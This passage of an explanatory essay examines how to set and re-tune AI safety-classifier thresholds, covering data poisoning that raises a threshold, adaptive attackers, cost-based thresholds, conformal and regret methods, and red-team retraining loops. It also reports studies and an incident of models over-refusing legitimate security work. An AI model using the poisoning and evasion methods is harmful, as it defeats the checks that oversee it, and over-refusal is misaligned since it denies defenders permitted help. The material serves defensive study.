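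The numbers in these examples are invented, and real attackers don't move in equal steps. But the efficiency ratio would be a poor guide with other numbers too, because it compares a threshold's results in two successive windows and doesn't measure how the threshold affected the attackers.

### Planted data

Attackers can also send requests to influence the tuning itself. This is a form of data poisoning, and it is easiest when the company tunes on traffic that nobody has checked.

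A company that uses the earlier shortcut of treating all its traffic as benign would set the threshold to flag the top 1%. With the usual benign scores, the threshold is 2.33 and the detection rate is 75%. If someone plants high-scoring requests that make up 0.9% of traffic, those requests fill most of the 1%, leaving room for only about 0.1% of genuine traffic. The threshold rises to about 3.09, and detection of other people's harmful requests falls from 75% to 47%.

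It doesn't matter to the attacker whether the system blocks the planted requests, as long as their scores enter the calculation. In a service with 10 million requests a day, they would amount to 90,000, which is a lot for one person but not for a network of automated accounts. If they made up more than 1% of traffic, they could push the threshold as high as their own scores.

Lowering the threshold this way is much harder. An attacker might try it to cause so many false alarms that the company switches the classifier off, but they would have to fill half of all traffic with low-scoring requests just to raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%.

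The walk-forward record is unlikely to reveal the planted requests. If they continue into the next window, the threshold of 3.09 flags exactly 1% of traffic there too, so the false-positive ratio is 1. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) warns of a similar gap in its own tests, which contaminated only the training data and so may understate failures in systems where the same bad data reach every stage.

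If the company tried to fix this by leaving flagged requests out of the calculation, each threshold would flag 1% of the requests that the previous one allowed, so the total share flagged would rise every round. After 13 rounds, or a year on a four-week schedule, the company would be flagging about 12% of benign traffic.

#### Gradual poisoning

Attackers can plant data slowly enough to avoid attention. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied this with a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector learned what was normal from one week's data and applied that standard to the next week, much like a walk-forward routine. An attacker who planned to flood part of the network could add extra traffic during the training week so that the flood would look less unusual.

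With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links for one week raised the miss rate to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic gradually, by about 5% each week for three weeks, half of the attacks escaped detection, because training on each week's data made the detector accept a little more traffic the following week.

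*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested three poisoning schemes against the same kind of detector and developed a defence. Such defences often use robust statistics, which limit how much a few extreme data points can change an estimate. For example, a few huge values can greatly change an average but barely affect a median. Robust statistics give little protection to a safety threshold set at the 99th percentile, because that threshold is supposed to depend on the most extreme 1% of scores.

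Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how effective poisoning can be against a simpler detector, which averages past data and flags anything more than a fixed distance from that average. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a particular item can move the average towards it by repeatedly adding points just inside the boundary.

The effort depends on how much history the detector keeps. If it starts with *n* data points and the attacker wants to move the centre by *D* radii, the number of planted points needed is:

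all history kept: at least *n* × (*e*^*D* − 1)

fixed number of points kept: *n* × *D*

For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, these formulas give:

| Distance to move the centre | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed if it keeps 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 |

A company that shortens its window to follow its users more closely also makes it easier for attackers to influence the tuning with planted data. This is an argument for anchored windows, although they recover slowly from sudden breaks in ordinary traffic. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise.

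The table assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data, which is very pessimistic for a large service. If the attacker controls a share *ν* of it, the expected movement of the centre cannot exceed *ν*/(1 − *ν*) radii, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.05 radii. The attacker would need half the data to move the centre by a full radius.

That limit assumes the detector keeps accepting all the normal data. If the centre moves so far that the detector starts rejecting normal points, the attacker's share of the accepted data grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard: if the false-positive rate exceeds a set limit, the operator restores an earlier version of the detector and pauses updates. With a 1% limit and an attacker who controls 5% of the data, the centre can move by about 0.06 radii on average.

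The result is encouraging for detectors that use averages, but it doesn't apply to a threshold that flags the top 1% of traffic. In the earlier example, planting less than 1% of the data did serious damage. The false-positive safeguard wouldn't have helped, because planted high scores reduce false alarms.

#### Defences for a threshold

The company could instead test each new threshold on a stored set of prompts that outsiders can't add to. A threshold of 3.09 would flag only 0.1% of the stored benign prompts instead of 1%, and 47% of the stored harmful ones instead of 75%. A gap that large should stop the update until somebody has looked into it. Ordinary drift can also cause a gap, so the company would need to refresh the stored set from sources it trusts.

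It could also limit how many requests each account contributes to the calculation. With a cap of 10 a day, the 90,000 planted requests would have to come from at least 9,000 accounts. Limiting how far the threshold can move in one round is less useful, because with a maximum step of 0.1, a patient attacker could still raise it from 2.33 to 3.09 in eight rounds.

Correct labels don't always prevent poisoning, because the planted data can be harmless. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) examines malware detectors that retrain on the files that differ most from earlier ones. In its poisoning attack, every planted file is benign and correctly labelled, but carries a pattern that the attacker will later use in malware. Retraining on the most unusual data is usually a sensible way to reduce labelling, but it also lets an attacker guess which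 data the company will choose.

Researchers have made some progress on detecting poisoning. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether adding data to a training set has changed a model's predictions too much. On a standard collection of small images, the test missed 9% of the attacks and cut their success rate to 3.5%. But the experiment compared poisoned data with a clean version of the same data, which a company that re-tunes on live traffic does not have unless it has built one.

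### People who don't adapt

The examples so far assume that every attacker adapts, but many people who misuse a chatbot probably don't. Someone who asks for something harmful on impulse may give up after one refusal. Others may lack the skill or patience to find a way around the classifier. A safeguard that stops these people is worth having even if it can't stop an expert.

Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful requests a day come from people who never adapt and 20 from people who do. At a threshold of 2.33, the classifier catches 60 of the first group's requests every day. It catches 15 of the second group's at first, but almost none once their average score has fallen to 0. Overall detection drops from 75% to about 60% and stays there. If every attacker adapted, as in the pursuit, it would fall to 1% at the same threshold.

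The company might then lower the threshold to about 1.58 to get back to 75% detection, which would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to nearly 6%. This would catch about 14 more requests from the people who don't adapt, but only one more from those who do. The overall detection rate would be back on target, but the problem that lowered it would remain. A company should therefore track the two groups separately as far as it can, especially if the people who adapt are also the ones most capable of causing serious harm.

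A classifier can also deter people who are able to adapt, by raising their costs. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, an adversary gives up when the cost of getting through exceeds the gain. If attempts are independent and each costs the same, the expected cost of one success is:

cost per success = cost per attempt / (1 − detection rate)

An attacker needs four attempts on average to succeed when the detection rate is 75%. The average rises to 20 attempts at 95% and 100 at 99%, so improving detection from 95% to 99% makes a successful attack take five times as much effort. The company can also increase the effort each attempt takes, for example by suspending accounts after repeated violations.

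This protection weakens once somebody finds a method that works every time, because they can reuse or share it with almost no effort. The long test of Anthropic's second Constitutional Classifiers and the quick bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards showed that current safeguards vary in how much effort it takes to find such a method.

How well a re-tuned threshold holds up therefore depends partly on how many blocked users adapt. A company can estimate this roughly from its logs by checking how often blocked users reword and resend a request, and how often the new version gets through. The estimate will be too low because the most careful users will open a new account before trying again. If few users adapt, re-tuning on recent data may work about as well as it does for ordinary drift. If many adapt, the company will need a procedure that doesn't treat past data as a guide to the next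 window, such as one with a regret guarantee, which limits the total loss even when an opponent chooses the data.

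## Is average past performance the right target?

Tuning a trading rule for the Sharpe ratio makes sense if gains in good windows can offset losses in bad ones, and traders can limit those losses by limiting their positions. Someone who never puts more than 5% of an account into one share, and doesn't borrow, can't lose more than 5% of the account on it. A safety team can't limit the harm from a missed request in this way. If one missed request helps somebody release a dangerous pathogen, years of accurate blocking won't make up for it.

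The detection rate is an average that counts every miss equally, so missing a request for a cruel joke lowers it as much as missing a request for help with a nerve agent.

### Good records before rare losses

*Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds* (Chan, Getmansky and colleagues, 2005) uses an invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how a good record can hide a large risk. The paper simulates the fund's trades using real market prices from 1992 to 1999.

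| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |

The fund sold put options, which pay the buyer if the index falls below a set level, in this case about 7% below its level at the time. In effect, it sold insurance against a crash. In most months the index didn't fall that far, and the fund kept the premiums.

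In its first 79 months, the fund had only two losing months, and the worse loss was 2.8%. It then lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, but recovered by the end of the year. Compounding the monthly returns gives a profit in all 16 half-years, so a trader who checked the results every six months, as Pardo did, would have missed even these losses. The simulation also starts after October 1987, when the index fell about 20% in a single day.

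A threshold that is too high can produce the same kind of record, with few complaints from users and nothing terrible happening until the wrong request gets through. Chan and colleagues point out that some insurers deliberately take on the risk of rare, extreme losses, but those insurers study the possible losses and set aside capital to cover them. An AI company couldn't cover a mass poisoning this way, because no reserve would undo the harm.

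A period without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a company thinks its yearly chance of a catastrophic miss is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability that the 10% figure is right falls only from 50% to 48%. After five years, or 65 rounds of re-tuning every four weeks, it is still 38%.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined a similar problem in engineering and concluded that nobody could yet validate extremely high reliability in systems that depend on complex software, even by combining test results with other kinds of evidence.

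Developers can learn more from a test if they measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. If every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, but a million prompts in real use have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

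The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts increases. Write each probability as 10 to the power of minus *k*. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies *k* for the riskiest prompt by roughly the same fraction:

| Number of prompts | *k* for the riskiest prompt | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
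| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The numbers in this table are invented, but the method did reasonably well on real models. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is much better than assuming the risk is zero because a test found no failures. The method still assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones and that attackers don't adapt, so the problems in the previous sections still apply.

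Several layers of safeguards may not solve the problem either. Chan and colleagues describe a model in which two funds' returns are normally unrelated, but a large shock hits both one time in 1,000. The correlation between the funds is about 0.01 overall and 0.91 during the shock. Similarly, if a classifier and a separate monitor each miss 5% of harmful requests independently, only 0.25% get past both, but a jailbreak that fools both would get through every time. Nobody could see that risk in logs from before the jailbreak was discovered.

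### A threshold based on costs

A company can allow for serious misses by choosing the threshold that gives the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule. Suppose a request has probability *h* of being harmful, and that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of flagging it is (1 − *h*) × the cost of a false positive. The expected cost of allowing it is *h* × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

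*h* / (1 − *h*) > cost of a false positive / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false positives, the company should flag any request with odds above 1 in 10,000, even though nearly all requests close to that threshold are harmless.

The best threshold also depends on what is at stake. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% if it approves a genuine one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a genuine one costs $20. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. By the same logic, a safety classifier should have a lower threshold for biological weapons than for insults.

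To turn the rule into a score, take the usual example in which benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1.5 is equally common in both groups, so it leaves the odds at the base rate. Each extra point multiplies the odds by *e*³, or about 20. The best threshold is therefore:

threshold = 1.5 + ln[(benign requests / harmful requests) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)] / 3

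If the cost of a miss rises tenfold, the threshold falls by ln(10)/3, or about 0.77. This is what happens in the service with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful:

| Cost of a miss, in false positives | Best threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | False positives a day | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,400 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 100,000 | 25 |
| 84,000 | 1.56 | 6% | 93% | 595,000 | 7 |
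| 840,000 | 0.79 | 21% | 99% | 2,140,000 | 1 |

A company that chooses the familiar 1% cap, shown in the first row, is in effect treating a miss as being as bad as about 8,400 false positives. With a 0.1% cap, the figure would be about 850. That ratio might be reasonable for spam, but it is hard to defend for nerve agents.

The formula's main weakness is that nobody knows these costs precisely. If a company's best guess is 84,000 but it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the right false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1% to 21%. Still, if the company states its guess, other people can dispute it.

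Even rules that seem to avoid the question imply an answer. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each of its classifiers. One maximises the Youden index, which adds the detection rate to the share of benign requests that the classifier allows, giving the two rates equal weight. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, this rule treats one miss as about as bad as 100,000 false positives, and it would set the threshold in this example at 1.5.

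The other threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so it misses none of them. In the same model, 100 harmful examples would put it at about 0.5 on average, where it would flag 31% of benign requests. With 1,000 examples, it would be about −0.2 and flag around 60%. Collecting more examples can lower the threshold but never raise it, and the next harmful request could still score lower than all of them.

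### Costs that change with each release

The harm from a miss depends partly on what the model can do. A chatbot that gives vague or wrong answers about growing a virus is less dangerous than one that can correct a scientist's mistakes. If a company puts a more capable model behind the same classifier, users' requests and their scores may stay the same, but each miss could do much more harm.

Suppose a new model makes a miss as harmful as 84,000 false positives, up from 8,400. Re-tuning on last month's benign scores would leave the threshold at 2.33, because those scores haven't changed. The total harm from errors would then be about 80% higher than at the new best threshold of 1.56. The detection ratio would still be 1, so the walk-forward record would look as good as before.

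The harm from a miss can also fall. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that a cybersecurity capability that seems advanced today may become a routine part of defensive work. If attackers can already do something with free tools, a chatbot that helps them do it adds little risk.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's relaunch takes this into account. It rates ways of getting around a model's cybersecurity safeguards from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores:

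- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, reviewers can raise but not lower the calculated level. They might raise it if, for instance, the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

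Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. A jailbreak with the same result in December 2021 would have been rated more severe, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating changes because, in Anthropic's words, "the baseline moved".

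The scale rates jailbreaks rather than individual requests, so a company can't use the scale's levels directly in the threshold formula. But the same reasoning affects what a classifier should block. Because Anthropic treats a search for software vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models can already do it, a rival's release could immediately change the right verdict on such a request. A classifier with a threshold fitted to old verdicts would keep blocking the request until somebody revised the labels.

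The harm from a false positive also changes over time. Fable 5's biology fallback was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. With a stronger fallback, users lose less when the classifier flags a harmless question.

Companies therefore have to estimate these costs before release from tests of the new model and its competitors. Anthropic, for example, introduced a broad biology block because of its tests of Fable 5, then narrowed the block in August.

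### What over-blocking costs

Keeping thresholds very strict permanently does harm too, including to some people who are trying to prevent attacks. A company might still be tempted to do it, because a catastrophe could be so damaging.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs.

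The models refused 21.8% of requests that claimed authorisation, for example by saying the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these claims from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

These figures measure refusals by the models themselves, not false positives from a safety classifier, and Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers as refusals. Newer models may behave differently. But the study shows that an average can hide very high refusal rates for important work.

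In a real case in July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers, and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

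Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, goes further and argues that safeguards slow defenders while attackers use models that don't refuse, and that open models have closed most of the reasoning gap that once made the restrictions worth tolerating. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, which sells security products and incident-response services. His employer could benefit if companies spend more on their own defences, though the Hugging Face case supports his basic complaint.

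His argument is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. Blocking those tasks slows defenders down and barely hinders attackers, so the threshold should be higher. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the newest models have, because an attacker can't get the same help by switching to an open model.

Strict biology safeguards have similar downsides. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A classifier that blocks everything resembling dangerous research will also block some work on treatments, and the resulting delays won't appear in a safety team's record of misses.

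*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes five criteria for weighing harm against benefit in each type of request. Two concern potential harm: how much the answer would contribute to an attack and how dangerous that attack would be. Two others are the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. The fifth, technical complexity, affects both harm and benefit. The criteria correspond fairly well to the quantities in the threshold formula, since a higher defensive benefit makes a false positive worse and frequent legitimate use lowers the odds of harm.

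A company can also use different thresholds for different users. Anthropic, for example, gives verified life scientists access to some of its models with looser biology safeguards. If harmful requests are ten times rarer among verified users, the formula raises their best threshold by 0.77. If a miss is as bad as 84,000 false positives, their false-positive rate would fall from 6% to 1%. The company would have to keep checking that these users are who they claim to be, because anyone who stole a verified account would also get the looser threshold.

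## Which procedures need fewer of these assumptions?

Walk-forward re-optimisation assumes that the next window resembles the last, that the company sees every outcome, that nobody reacts to the tuning, and that average performance is the right target. Several other procedures need fewer of these assumptions, but each still needs at least one, so a company would probably have to combine them.

### Correcting the threshold after every error

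Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how new requests relate to old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for forecasts that give a range of likely values, but a company could use the same rule to control false positives. It would keep a sample of benign scores and a setting, *a*, and choose the threshold that flags a share *a* of the sample. After each new benign request, it would update the setting:

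next *a* = *a* + γ × (α − error)

Here α is the target false-positive rate and γ is the step size. The error is 1 if the system flags the request and 0 if it doesn't. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.01, each benign request that passes raises *a* by 0.0001, and each false positive lowers it by 0.0099. These changes cancel out when the system flags 1 benign request in 100.

For any sequence of *T* benign requests, starting from a setting of *a*₁, Gibbs and Candès prove that:

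|false-positive rate − α| ≤ (max(*a*₁, 1 − *a*₁) + γ) / (γ*T*)

This works because the setting can't move far outside the range 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the system flags nothing, so there are no false positives and the setting rises again. If it goes above 1, the system flags everything and the setting falls. With the numbers above and a starting setting of 1%, the bound is 100/*T*, which is 10 percentage points after 1,000 requests and 0.1 points after 100,000.

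Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share-price volatility, using a forecasting model re-fitted on a rolling window of 1,250 trading days. The forecast ranges were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, coverage fell far below 90% with a fixed setting but stayed close to it with the adaptive version. Gibbs and Candès chose the four shares in their main comparison because the fixed version had failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 shares they examined.

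With a step size of 0.01, two false positives in quick succession can push the setting below zero. The system then flags nothing, harmful or not, until about 98 more benign requests have passed. A step size of 0.0001 makes the setting much steadier, but the bound becomes about 9,900/*T*, so it takes 10 million requests, a day's traffic in the running example, for the bound to fall to 0.1 points.

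The bound also allows errors to cluster, so nearly all of a day's false positives could fall on toxicologists. Later versions control errors better over time, but not between groups. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods that don't require the size of the shift to be known. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that adapts faster with the same long-run guarantee.

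The company still has to observe the method's errors. False positives are easy to observe if harm is so rare that the company can treat all traffic as benign, although planted high-scoring requests would then raise the threshold. Misses are much harder to observe. Even if the company learned about all 100 harmful requests each day, it would need ten days to collect 1,000, and the bound on the miss rate would still be 10 points.

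The bound holds for any sequence, even one in which attackers choose each request after seeing the latest threshold. But it covers only one of the two error rates. If the company in the earlier pursuit example used this method to hold detection at 75%, it would achieve that rate in the long run, but its false-positive rate would climb as before.

### Guarantees for a frozen threshold

A company that prefers to freeze its threshold between rounds can use conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced. For false positives, it chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

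(false positives in the sample + 1) / (sample size + 1) ≤ cap

This procedure is almost the same as the re-tuning step described earlier. With 6,400 benign requests and a 1% cap, the threshold can flag at most 63 of them, instead of 64. With that correction, the expected false-positive rate on the next request is at most 1%, provided that request comes from the same mix as the sample. The guarantee is an average over possible samples, so any particular threshold can still exceed the cap.

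The rule can also cap misses, but then the sample must consist of harmful requests. With fewer than 99 of them, no threshold meets a 1% cap and the company has to block everything. The rule can weight some misses more heavily than others, which relaxes the assumption that the plain average is the right target. But if the worst miss counts as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, the minimum sample grows from 99 to 99,999.

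*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) used conformal risk control to set a single alarm threshold on safety scores. The false-alarm rate stayed within its target in the paper's tests. Detection was close to 100% with a scoring model trained for the dataset it scored, but stayed below 80% when the general-purpose Llama Guard scored conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. The guarantee of conformal risk control also depends on the first assumption of walk-forward re-optimisation. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested the method on streams of maths problems with a 5% error limit. It exceeded the limit in all ten runs on an adversarial stream, with an error rate of 5.4%, and in all ten on another shifted stream, with 14.6%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which tests safeguards on the tools that language models use, found that violations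 under frozen thresholds increased with the size of the shift. When the data were very noisy, recalibrating during use roughly halved the violations.

A company can add an alarm that goes off when the guarantee may no longer hold. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases its alarm on a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that new data differ from old data. If the data haven't changed, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $*c* is at most 1/*c*. An alarm that goes off when the gambler reaches $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off by mistake, however long it runs.

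WATCH is also designed to adapt to harmless changes by giving more weight to old cases that resemble new ones. In one example, a hospital's model for predicting sepsis gets more young patients, whom it already handles well, so no alarm is needed. If a new microbe makes children much sicker, the alarm goes off, but detecting this second kind of change requires data on true outcomes. The weighting also needs an extra assumption that early versions of the paper left out, and similar weighting failed for three of the four safety classifiers in Leong's study.

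### Learning from random labels

When labels are scarce, the company can choose at random which requests to label. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a version of adaptive conformal inference for this case. If reviewers label 1 request in 100, each labelled request moves the setting 100 times as far. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that the long-run guarantee still holds. But to avoid large swings in the setting, the company would need a step size about 100 times smaller, and the bound would take about 100 times as many requests to become as tight as it would if every request were labelled.

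*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the system never learns whether its own decisions were right. The system either decides a case itself or sends it to a person or stronger model for a label, and it learns only from the cases it sends. The paper mentions safety monitoring for language models as a natural use. Over *T* requests, the method sends a random share of about *T*^(−1/3) for labelling, and its expected accuracy falls short of the chosen target by an amount that shrinks at the same rate.

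With 10 million requests, that is about 0.46% of them, or 46,000 labels. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, those labels would include a harmful request only about once every two days. The method doesn't require seeing every outcome, but it doesn't make rare harms easier to find.

### Regret, and opponents who react

Skalse and colleagues adapt a standard method of online learning. The system keeps a list of candidate thresholds, gives more weight to those that would have done well on the labelled requests, and picks one at random according to the weights. The usual measure of success is regret:

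regret = total loss of the thresholds used − total loss of the best single threshold on the same requests

The guarantee needs no assumption that the future resembles the past. With the recommended settings and *M* candidate thresholds, the proof gives an expected regret of at most:

(1 + 2√ln *M*) × *T*^(2/3)

For 100 candidates and 10 million requests, the bound is about 246,000, where 1 is the largest possible loss on a single request. This equals about 2.5% of the number of requests, but only 100 requests are harmful, so the system could miss all of them and still satisfy the bound.

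The proof also assumes an opponent who fixes the whole sequence of requests in advance. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) explains why regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts. Regret compares the thresholds the company used with an alternative threshold on the same requests, but attackers would have sent different requests under the alternative. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation in this situation.

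Suppose a lenient threshold on the first day lets someone discover a jailbreak that gets past every threshold. From the second day onwards, all thresholds do equally badly, so regret is close to zero. A stricter threshold on the first day might have prevented the discovery, but ordinary regret does not measure that effect.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which includes the reaction:

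policy regret = total loss of the thresholds used − total loss if the company had used the best single threshold from the start

They prove that no method can guarantee a low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, using an opponent much like the one in the example, who punishes the first choice forever. If the opponent remembers only the last *m* rounds, there is a remedy. The company keeps each choice fixed for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than *m*, and learns only from the block's average loss. If *R*(*J*) is the ordinary regret after *J* rounds, then:

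policy regret ≤ τ × *R*(*T*/τ) + *Tm*/τ + τ

The frozen window in walk-forward re-optimisation is a block of this kind. Freezing the threshold gives attackers time to finish reacting to it, so the company can see how well the threshold performs afterwards. A company that re-tunes every day may never learn this.

The bound is weak over periods that matter to a company. Suppose attackers have a one-week memory and ordinary regret after *J* rounds is only √*J*. Over 1,000 days, the best block length is about seven weeks, and policy regret could still equal about 410 days of the worst possible loss. A published jailbreak is worse, because attackers can keep using it indefinitely. I would therefore treat policy regret as a good way to think about the problem, but I would not rely on it as a guarantee.

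### Planning for the worst case

A company can also decide in advance how far attackers could plausibly move and set its threshold for that. In the usual model, with average scores of 0 for benign requests and 3 for harmful ones, the false-positive rate needed to catch at least 75% of harmful requests depends on the largest drop in harmful scores the company plans for:

| Largest drop planned for | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection if the drop happens | Detection if scores don't change |
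|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 3% | 75% | 88% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 9% | 75% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 20% | 75% | 99% |

With 10 million requests a day, planning for a drop of 1 instead of none adds about 820,000 false positives a day, whether or not anyone attacks.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how a company can use real examples to allow for possible changes in its inputs. For each example, the company replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss over a set of possible changes, then applies conformal risk control as usual. For example, it might write 50 disguised versions of each harmful prompt and use the lowest score among them. The company can also set separate limits for several harms, find the threshold each limit requires, and use the strictest one.

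This avoids the assumption that nobody reacts, as long as the reactions stay within the planned range. If the company plans for a drop of 1 and attackers cause a drop of 1.5, detection falls to 57%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) states the same limit for its safeguards on AI agents, whose guarantee covers a declared, bounded adversary but not arbitrary shifts.

Gibbs and Candès contrast their method, adaptive conformal inference, with earlier work by Cauchois and colleagues, which fixes one cautious setting for every shift up to a given size. The adaptive method can be less cautious because it learns the size of the shift from its errors, but it loses this advantage when the errors are misses that no one detects. A fixed worst-case threshold therefore makes most sense for harms such as biological weapons, where a miss could be catastrophic and the company can't wait to learn from it.

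### Attacking each candidate before release

Before releasing a candidate threshold, the company could give it to a red team, a group paid to try to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The red team's attempts can show how attackers would respond to the new threshold, which the company can't learn from old logs. These attempts would replace the harmful half of the out-of-sample test, while later traffic would still supply the benign half.

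When attackers test each candidate, they react to the actual candidate, and the company already knows that their requests are harmful, so it doesn't have to search millions of conversations for harmful ones. The attacks must be fresh each time. If the company reuses last month's successful prompts to choose among 20 candidates, those prompts become in-sample data, and a high detection rate on them is weak evidence that the chosen candidate will detect the next attack.

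*Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal, Then Building Agents to Beat It*, a 2026 conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju published by SecWest, describes a continuous version. AI agents invent new attacks, disguise them with several layers of jailbreak techniques, and send them to the live classifier. The next round of training includes confirmed misses and legitimate prompts that the classifier wrongly blocked. The team releases a retrained model only if detection holds up and false positives stay within a set limit.

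That gate matches the two release conditions in the earlier discussion of Anthropic's November pause. The talk's abstract contains no figures, so it is evidence that a team has built such a loop, but not of how well the loop works. According to the abstract, agents also produce so many supposed failures that sorting the real ones from the false ones becomes a job in itself.

The test still relies on the red team being at least as skilled and persistent as real attackers. The share of red-team attacks that get through also doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary traffic, where many harmful requests come from people who don't adapt. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test before release can rule out an opponent who behaves normally until the test is over, though continued monitoring with the power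 to withdraw approval can limit the extra harm.

### Responding to events

On a four-week schedule, a jailbreak that appears the day after a re-tuning could work for almost four weeks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a faster approach, in which the company updates its safeguards as soon as it sees a new kind of attack. The study used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with a classifier that screened incoming prompts.

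The best method needed only one successful example of each attack strategy. A language model wrote about 1,000 similar attacks from each example, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these together with harmless prompts. They then reset its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 for new variants of the same strategies.

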